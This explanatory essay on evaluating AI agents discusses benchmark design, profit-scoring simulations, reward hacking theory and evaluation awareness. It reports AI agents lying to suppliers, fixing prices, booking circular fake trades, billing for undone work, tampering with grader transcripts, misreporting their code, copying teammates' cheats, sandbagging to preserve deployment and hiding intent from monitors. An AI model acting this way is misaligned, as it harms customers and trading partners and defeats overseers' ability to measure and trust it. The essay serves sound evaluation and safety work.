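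Ndzomga recommends using only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Across seven benchmarks, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and the resulting rankings were closer to the full ones than those from random subsets of the same size. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help to rank them. For example, when Yao and colleagues described the bug to five agents on SWEeper-Bench instead of asking them to find it, pass rates rose from 35.0–51.5% to 96.0–96.5%, and the differences between agents almost disappeared.

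The method needs results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and it failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. As agents improve, tasks of medium difficulty become easy, so the evaluator has to select tasks again.

A high rank correlation is also less reassuring when you compare two similar agents. With a new harness, the best methods ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, but many of those pairs were probably easy to order because one agent was much better. Mistakes are most likely between agents with similar scores, and buyers are often choosing between such agents.

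A ranking also can't show whether an agent is worth using at all. The refund agent could rank first among ten agents and still lose money on an average case. Leaving out the tasks that most agents solve could hide the reason for the loss, if those tasks are the ordinary requests on which the agent occasionally makes a very expensive mistake.

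## What a single score leaves out

A score ranks agents only by what it counts. If a firm scored its refund agent on the money it saved, the agent could climb the ranking by turning away customers entitled to a refund. Write S for the score and H for the harm that the score leaves out, in the same units. What the agent is really worth is then

W = S − H

If a trick gains $300 that the score counts but causes $500 in losses that it leaves out, the agent's score rises by $300 while its worth falls by $200. An honest agent that passes up the trick drops in the ranking. A builder who always keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to select versions that use such tricks, even if nobody intended it. Held-out tasks don't prevent this, because the trick may work as well on new tasks as on familiar ones. A more accurate grader doesn't prevent it either if it only measures the same gains more exactly.

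Simulated businesses are a good place to measure how often this happens, because profit is the obvious score and many ways of increasing it harm someone else.

### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could act coherently over a long period by having them run a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple: order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices, collect the cash and pay a $2 daily fee. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. Across ten runs by the two best models, only one finished with more cash than the $500 it started with. A different run had the highest net worth, so scoring by cash would have changed which run came first. In the run with the highest net worth, the model had kept ordering new products instead of using what it had in storage.

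Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, switched to scoring agents by their cash in Vending-Bench 2. The agent again starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The run ends early if it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for suppliers and bargains with them by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait and switch, deliveries arrive late, and trusted suppliers go out of business. Customers can write in to demand refunds. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the agent in its instructions that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

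The scoring rule is clear, but it leaves a lot out. Unsold stock on the last day counts for nothing, so an agent scores best by letting the machine run empty by then, which an owner who planned to stay in business wouldn't want. Refunding an unhappy customer lowers the balance, at least at first, and so does paying for goods that a supplier forgot to charge for. Saving money by lying also raises the score as much as saving it by honest bargaining.

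In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run their own machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each agent is still scored on its own balance. According to a reference page titled *Andon Labs*, the arena prompt used for Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

Press reports sometimes confuse the two versions. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents this as the result of a year of "competitive" operation. In the arena round of 24 July, according to TechFeed, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200). The version affects conduct as well as earnings, because an agent running a machine alone has no rivals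 to fix prices with. Arena balances also depend on the rivals, so balances from different rounds aren't comparable.

### Earnings and conduct in 2026

Andon Labs reads the agents' emails, notes and reasoning as well as their balances. By May 2026 it had reported deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 then behaved better but earned less, both alone and in the arena. It still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and Andon Labs found no instance of the earlier deceptive behaviour.

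We would expect this if misconduct raised earnings, but it could also have other causes. A post listed on Backlist points out that Opus 4.8's system card describes weak robustness against adversarial agents. An agent that dishonest suppliers can easily fool will earn less, even if it is honest itself. Opus 4.8 also did poorly at its highest reasoning setting, for reasons unrelated to ethics.

The improvement in conduct didn't last. In June, Andon Labs called Claude Fable 5 a step back toward the earlier models. The model lied to suppliers about competing quotes, and in one run it planned to control prices by turning a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs for Fable 5 and 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a split at least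 this uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the counts alone are only suggestive.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price-fixing agreement it had proposed itself, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Its score doesn't reflect the harm that the agreement did to customers or that the breach did to the rivals who had kept to it.

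Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three newer models, with six solo runs each and four arena games between them. Because models often misremember prices, the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. All three models lied even by this cautious standard.

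Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was paying one supplier $1.35 per can of soda but told another that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price, so the lie saved it 35 cents a can. In another run, Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the lower figures as what its previous distributor had charged. But it also considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games.

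The table shows how little the balances reveal about conduct:

| Model | Average balance alone | Arena balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 (July) | Cartels in all six arena games, invented supplier bids |
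| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 (July) | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | – | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so a high score is compatible with good conduct, at least in this simulation. But GPT-6 Sol came within 7% of Astra's balance while cheating its suppliers, so the score alone doesn't show a buyer whether an agent behaves well.

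The comparison also can't show how much a model gains by lying, because the models differ in many other ways. Astra might have earned even more by lying. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the same model with and without permission to lie, or repeat the simulation with suppliers who check the model's claims.

The prompt made the balance the sole criterion and the suppliers weren't real, which is a reason not to treat the rates of misconduct as forecasts. But an agent's owner would still want to know how it interprets a narrow target. Companies set real employees profit targets without expecting them to invent invoices, and some of the models pursued the balance without lying.

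### CoffeeBench: misconduct between firms

GPT-6 Astra's good record didn't carry over to another simulation. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an agent. The model under test ran one roaster for 90 days and was scored on its net income, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, but with only three runs each, the difference is too small to rank them. The next model made $5,577.

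The score does not distinguish between creating new value and taking money from others in the market. Sonnet 5.5 paid farmers about $4 a kilogram for coffee that cost the other models $5 to $7, and Sugiura and colleagues conclude that much of its lead came at the farms' expense and added no value to the market as a whole. This was ordinary hard bargaining. None of the tested agents misbehaved in these runs, and none traded with or messaged the rival roaster. But someone who cared about the whole supply chain would rank the agents differently.

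The researchers then changed the target, telling both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced, and that only revenue mattered. On the first day GPT-6 Astra proposed that each roaster sell the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in sales, but neither would be better off.

When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival firm, it refused, on the ground that the revenue would have no economic substance. Other rivals usually agreed:

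| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target, stock kept at purchase price | Net-income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The figures count runs with at least one circular trade at an inflated price. They suggest that this kind of misconduct depends on both firms, and testing one agent in isolation would miss that dependence. With three runs per pairing, the exact rates are uncertain.

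Replacing revenue with net income didn't solve the problem by itself. Two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each booked a profit of almost $12,000, because the kilogram it had bought counted as stock worth $12,000, and stock becomes an expense only when the firm uses or sells it. One agent even turned away real orders, because roasting coffee for them would have used up the expensive kilogram first.

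The last column shows the results when the researchers revalued all stock at recent market prices at the end of the run. This would cut the $12,000 kilogram to roughly its normal price and cancel the profit, and inflated trades became rare. But the two GPT-6 Astra agents found another loophole. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation accepted.

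Changing the instructions worked better. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud eliminated the inflated trades. The agents then pursued their targets by lawful methods such as selling below cost. Selling below cost is honest, but under a revenue target it can still ruin a firm because the target doesn't reward profit.

GPT-6 Astra described these trades openly to the other firm and called one of them "transparent". Its clean record on Vending-Bench came from a count of lies to trading partners, and that kind of count would probably have missed these trades. As with any score, good conduct on one measure is weak evidence of good conduct on another.

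### Real businesses

Simulated suppliers and customers can't lose real money. In the second half of 2026, two experiments of about three days each let agents deal with real people. In the first, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, and together they spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on purchases.

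All seven agents tied at zero revenue, but they behaved differently. Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them, and Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, but if a single recipient had paid, Qwen would have had the highest revenue of the seven.

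Andon Labs set stricter rules in *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), where agents think of their own business ideas and compete for real profit. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and a browser. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get simply by asking a chatbot.

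After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money:

| Model | Loss of each business | Total sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything, because it spent only $65 per business on advertising and so lost less than the others. An agent that spent nothing would have finished at zero and beaten all 15 businesses. The score works as designed, since a firm that loses $89 is better off than one that loses $203. But it can't be a good measure of the ability to run a business if doing nothing gets the top result.

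The order could easily change over a longer period. Suppose two businesses each spend $150 on their launch. One then makes a profit of $5 a day, and the other loses $5 a day because its advertising costs more than it brings in. After three days they are down $135 and $165, but after 90 days the first is up $300 and the second is down $600. The $30 gap at three days is much smaller than the spread among five businesses run by the same model, so it is hard to distinguish the two from a three-day trial.

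Claude Fable 5.2's 11 sales are some evidence that people wanted what it offered. A few more months might have turned them into a profit, or produced larger losses if finding each new customer cost more than that customer paid. Its lead over Gemini 4 Neon and its deficit to GPT-6.2 Astra are based on five businesses per model, and one of Claude Fable 5.2's, which sold funeral programmes, accounts for half of its total loss. A longer trial would also leave time for late costs to appear, such as refunds, disputed payments and complaints, and would show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was saving its capital for later or had no plan for using it.

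Evaluators can make a score easier to interpret by including a baseline that does nothing. In CoffeeBench, a roaster that only waits loses $2,806 because it still has to pay its daily costs, and every model beat it. A simple rule is a more demanding baseline. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, and four of the five agents did worse than an ordinary inventory-control rule.

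### Charging for harm

The most direct remedy is to subtract something from the score for each breach of the rules. Take an invented case in which agent A earns $11,000 with 11 breaches, and agent B earns $9,200 with 2. If each breach costs c dollars, their scores are

A: 11,000 − 11c
B: 9,200 − 2c

A earns $1,800 more than B but commits 9 more breaches, so their scores are equal when c is $200 per breach. A leads $9,900 to $9,000 when c is $100, but B leads $8,600 to $7,700 when c is $300.

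If the agent's owner sets the price of a breach, the owner might count only what it costs the firm, such as a lost supplier or a fine. Most of the harm falls on other people, so this price will usually be too low. The victim's loss is a better starting point, but it varies from one breach to the next. Opus 5.5's false quote of 35 cents off each soda counts as one lie whatever the order size, but it would cost the supplier $70 on an order of 200 cans and $350 on an order of 1,000. Only the second loss is above the $200 threshold.

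Charging exactly the supplier's loss would also only cancel the agent's gain, leaving it no reason either to lie or to avoid lying. A designer who wants to discourage a practice has to charge more than it brings in. In AutoVend, the agent starts with 40,000 yuan and is fined 1,000 yuan for each expired item it sells. Forty such sales would use up its starting cash, so the fine works almost like a ban.

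Penalties also depend on the evaluator finding the breaches. If the evaluator finds only half of each agent's breaches, the penalty per breach at which B overtakes A doubles to $400. If A hides its breaches better, so that the evaluator finds 2 of A's 11 and both of B's, A stays ahead however large the penalty is. Raising the penalty then increases the reward for hiding breaches.

### Ruling agents out

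For some acts, no deduction from the score seems adequate. Few firms, for example, would want to weigh profit against billing strangers for work that was never done. The evaluator can instead use a gate, as AgentSWE does for its technical rules, so that any such act results in a score of zero.

A gate removes the need to weigh breaches against utility, but the evaluator still has to decide how many breaches to allow. If one breach is enough to fail, A and B both score zero, although B behaved much better. If the gate allows up to three breaches, B passes and A fails, but the gate doesn't distinguish an agent with three breaches from one with none. An agent that has learned the limit can also commit up to three breaches without penalty.

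A gate excludes agents only for the behavior it covers. If Vending-Bench 2 had a gate for lying to suppliers, GPT-6 Astra would keep first place, and GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 would be disqualified. GPT-5.6 Sol would then rank second among the seven models in the table above, even though it talked its rivals into a price floor and then undercut them.

False alarms are a serious problem in long runs. If a checker wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, a completely honest agent would be flagged at least once in about 95% of 3,000-message runs. A gate therefore works best for acts that leave clear evidence, such as an invoice with no matching work, and a person should check each flag before a run scores zero. A penalty is better suited to lies that depend on what the agent knew or intended, because one mistaken flag does less damage.

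### Several measures or one number

The evaluator can also report earnings, breaches and costs separately, so that a total doesn't hide any of them. For example, Vending-Bench 2 doesn't deduct the cost of running the model from an agent's earnings. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381, which is well within the noise of a handful of runs. In AutoVend, the agents rank in a different order by returns per dollar spent on the model than by returns alone.

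But someone with separate measures still has to choose between agents. In the invented case, A is better on earnings and B is better on conduct, so both are on the frontier. Adding measures makes this more common, since almost any agent will be best at something, and its maker can advertise that result. Gains on separate measures can also mislead. Shi and colleagues found that gains on individual operating measures often didn't make the business grow, because the costs of inventory and restocking offset them. Net assets, a single number, reflected those costs.

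A stronger argument for a single number is that anyone who has to choose will use one anyway. A firm that sees both sets of figures and picks A has decided that avoiding a breach is worth less than $200 to it, while picking B means it is worth more. Writing the price down lets other people question it, including those who would bear the harm, and makes it harder to apply one price to a favoured agent and another to its rival. Some procedures can't work without a single number. The outer loop of AIDE² has to accept or reject each rewrite automatically, so whatever its grade leaves out has no influence on which agent is kept.

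The objection to a single score is that it can make a moral or political choice look like a measurement. A supplier, a customer and a shareholder may have good reasons to put different prices on the same lie, and averaging their prices wouldn't settle the disagreement. It helps to publish the parts of the score along with the total, and the price per breach at which the ranking changes. In the invented case, readers only have to decide whether a breach costs more or less than $200. Readers who put it at $500 and at $5,000 will both choose B.

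## Agents that exploit or recognise the test

Penalties and gates for misconduct only work if the score depends on what the agent did. Even when the tasks are kept hidden, an agent can undermine this by finding a way to score well without doing the task, or by acting differently because it recognises the test.

### How a proxy separates from its target

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Suppose the refund firm scores its human clerks by how many requests they close. Clerks normally close a request by settling it, so those who close more also satisfy more customers. An agent with the same target may find other ways to close requests, such as marking them as settled when they aren't. The correlation between closed requests and satisfied customers may not hold for behaviour that no clerk tried.

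Reward hacking means raising the measured score without making the improvement it is meant to measure. Optimising the score harder, whether by training an agent or by choosing among many versions of it, makes reward hacking more likely because a wider search reaches more unusual behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, the reward being measured, until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A proxy that has worked so far can therefore fail with a more capable agent.

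### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse and colleagues compare policies, which are rules for how an agent acts in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that the proxy prefers the policy that is really worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

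Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Ignoring one room never reverses a preference |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
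| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen (3) |

Ignoring the kitchen is safe in the first row only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning the kitchen has a true utility of 1 but scores 0 on the proxy, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

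Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem applies when the available policies include an open set, roughly a region in which the agent's probabilities can all vary a little in any direction. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof relies on the fact that average reward is a weighted sum:

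J(π) = Σ F(s, a) × R(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less. Each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest as F changes. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. This is still true if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain open regions.

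For a finite list of policies, however, such as ten finished agents that a buyer can choose from, any true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward that isn't constant can only rank the policies in one order or its reverse. The corrected theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the buyer's score may not be one.

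Both theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so they don't apply directly to an agent working on the open web. They also show only that hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since a proxy for washing dishes would count as hackable just because some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change.

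Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a looser standard in *Correlated Proxies*, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. It starts from a reference policy, such as the clerks' current practice, under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A refund agent that cuts some corners but serves customers better than the clerks would meet this standard. The looser standard is more useful to a firm deciding whether to replace its clerks.

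### Agents that studied their grader

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the benchmark scored them rather than stealing the answers.

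OpenAI had accidentally made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so those agents could pass only by deceiving the grader. They wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts to check how they had reached each answer. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for other agents. Hiding the answers would not have removed the motive, because the agents wanted to know about the grader.

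The investigators had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They concentrated on one week and didn't check OpenAI's account of the incident.

The incident also shows why evaluators can't assume that separately launched runs are independent. Suppose the results of any two of 100 runs have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of their average is then

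1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9

times what it would be for independent runs, so the 100 runs are about as informative as nine. Casheekar and Tangirala advise evaluators to model such connections or to treat the connected runs as one unit.

How much the agents influenced one another is unclear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined may therefore have been unusually receptive.

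### Cheating that spreads between agents

An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding what each agent sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass it, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the fault.

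When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a cheat the tests had accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members also cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given the sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it. An evaluator could easily include such a sentence without expecting it to matter.

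Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. The code in the record was identical, so the drop suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. The remaining copying suggests that they also learn a method from the record, since the cheat passed a test that honest code couldn't.

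Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before the cheat was accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two warnings. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Cheating partly carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

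Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages don't predict how often agents will cheat in other work. But the experiments show that testing an agent alone can greatly understate how often it will cheat in a team.

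### An audit of ten benchmarks

Vaid chose problems with a faulty test, but popular benchmarks also have many exploitable flaws. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for ways to score well without doing the tasks. Its exploits had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model during an evaluation. On nine of ten agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. It reported 219 flaws in all.

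Agents trigger accidental grader errors by chance, but they can seek out exploits. If an exploit works on every task, the grader accepts nearly every failure, so an agent that can't solve anything scores nearly 100%. BenchJack's results show that such scores are possible but not how often agents have obtained them, so they aren't a reason to dismiss every published result on these benchmarks.

The researchers then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack on the patched version. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but on six benchmarks BenchJack found new ones that left at least half of the previously exploitable tasks still exploitable. The other four had safer design features, such as strong isolation between the agent and the grader. After three rounds of patching, fewer than 10% of their tasks remained exploitable, and none did on WebArena and OSWorld.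 A more capable agent might still find exploits on those two benchmarks that BenchJack missed.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that someone is testing it. It can distort the score even on a task the agent has never seen, because the agent only has to notice that the situation looks like a test. Clues may include a customer with an implausible name or a prompt that offers an unusually convenient chance to misbehave.

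Let U_T be the agent's expected utility when it believes it is in a test, and U_O its expected utility when it doesn't. Suppose it holds this belief in a share q of test cases and a share r of real ones. If the cases are otherwise alike, and the belief doesn't depend on how hard a case is, the average score differs from the average in real use by

(q − r) × (U_T − U_O)

For example, the refund agent might make its costly mistake in one in 1,000 of the cases it classifies as tests, but in one in 100 of the others. Then U_T is about +0.80 and U_O is −1.01. If it classifies every case correctly, the firm measures a gain of about 0.80 per test case but loses 1.01 per real case.

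Recognising a test can also lower an agent's score. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing organisation Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes how a model that detects a safety test may try harder to pass, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because they seem to have no real consequences.

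Recognising a test can also help an agent cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the web-research benchmark and obtained its answers.

Developers have begun to measure how often awareness of a test affects behaviour, but not how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model connected this awareness to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The 43% gives some idea of q in the formula above, but U_T − U_O remains unknown.

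### Claude Fable 5.2 under test

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported a small experiment with a honeypot, a test environment that gives the agent an opportunity to cheat. One version of the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut changed as follows:

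| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took only a couple of days. Because such tests are expensive, it used one honeypot and the one change of wording that seemed most telling. The line may also have worked as a hint about what the evaluator wanted, and not only as a sign of a test. If so, Fable 5.1 had the same hint and hardly responded to it. The result is good evidence that this wording affected Fable 5.2 in this environment, but it is weak evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

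In other runs, on a larger set of honeypots still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The model misreported what its code did in some of its solutions, and peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged them. It also cheated on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't a honeypot. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and behaves differently mainly in honeypots it can recognise.

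On Vending-Bench 2, the same model's suspicion may have lowered its score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, describes how the model recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including its use of a reference price and a set price sensitivity for each product. The model suspected that supplier bankruptcies were traps and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods.

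Fable 5.2 finished twelfth with $9,628, far behind Gemini 4 Carbon's $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of the gap to excessive caution. The model also had trouble keeping track of information, and Andon Labs had already recorded a slightly lower average for Opus 5.5. Knowing about a benchmark usually inflates a model's score, but here it may have lowered it. To estimate the effect of the model's suspicion, Andon Labs could rerun the simulation with different products and a different kind of business, which the model would be less likely to connect with the paper.

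### Private graders and logs

An evaluator can run the grader on a separate system that the agent can't reach, and keep its criteria private. BenchJack's patching results are good evidence for this separation, and reward hacking fell in AIDE², which selected agents by a private grade. But keeping a bad criterion private doesn't fix it, and can keep outside researchers from finding it. The evaluator could publish the grader once its tasks are no longer in use. A private grader also does little about evaluation awareness, because an agent can recognise a test without knowing anything about the grader.

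Reading an agent's logs can reveal shortcuts that aren't visible in its score, as happened on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The agent's own account isn't enough, because it can be wrong, as when Fable 5.2 misreported solutions. The evaluator should compare that account with the code and with records that the agent can't change. If 7% of transcripts contain alterations, a random sample of 42 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though whoever reads the sample still has to notice it.

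An agent may recognise a test without giving any visible sign. *where we are on evaluation awareness* also reports that researchers who examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning either in its written reasoning.

Training an agent against behaviour found in its logs can make the logs less informative. Vaid describes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor judged free of cheating. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intent. Filtering out training examples that show evaluation awareness may not stop it from increasing. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher recalls that it still rose during a short training run after the team had done this.

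### Later results and ordinary use

A gain that comes from exploiting the grader should mostly disappear in real use. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend calling a result final only when nothing still pending can change it. For refunds, that might mean waiting 60 days for any disputed payments or repeat complaints. A request that the agent closed improperly would then count as a success on the first day but not after 60 days.

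Suppose a new version of the refund agent scores 8 points higher than the old one on held-out cases, but only 1 point higher after 60 days of real use. The new version may have exploited the test, or the real requests may differ from the test cases. The firm can learn more by randomly assigning real requests to the two versions over the same period, but this takes time and exposes customers to an agent that may be worse. If the firm uses the 60-day result to choose many later versions, that result also becomes a proxy, and an agent could improve it by discouraging complaints.

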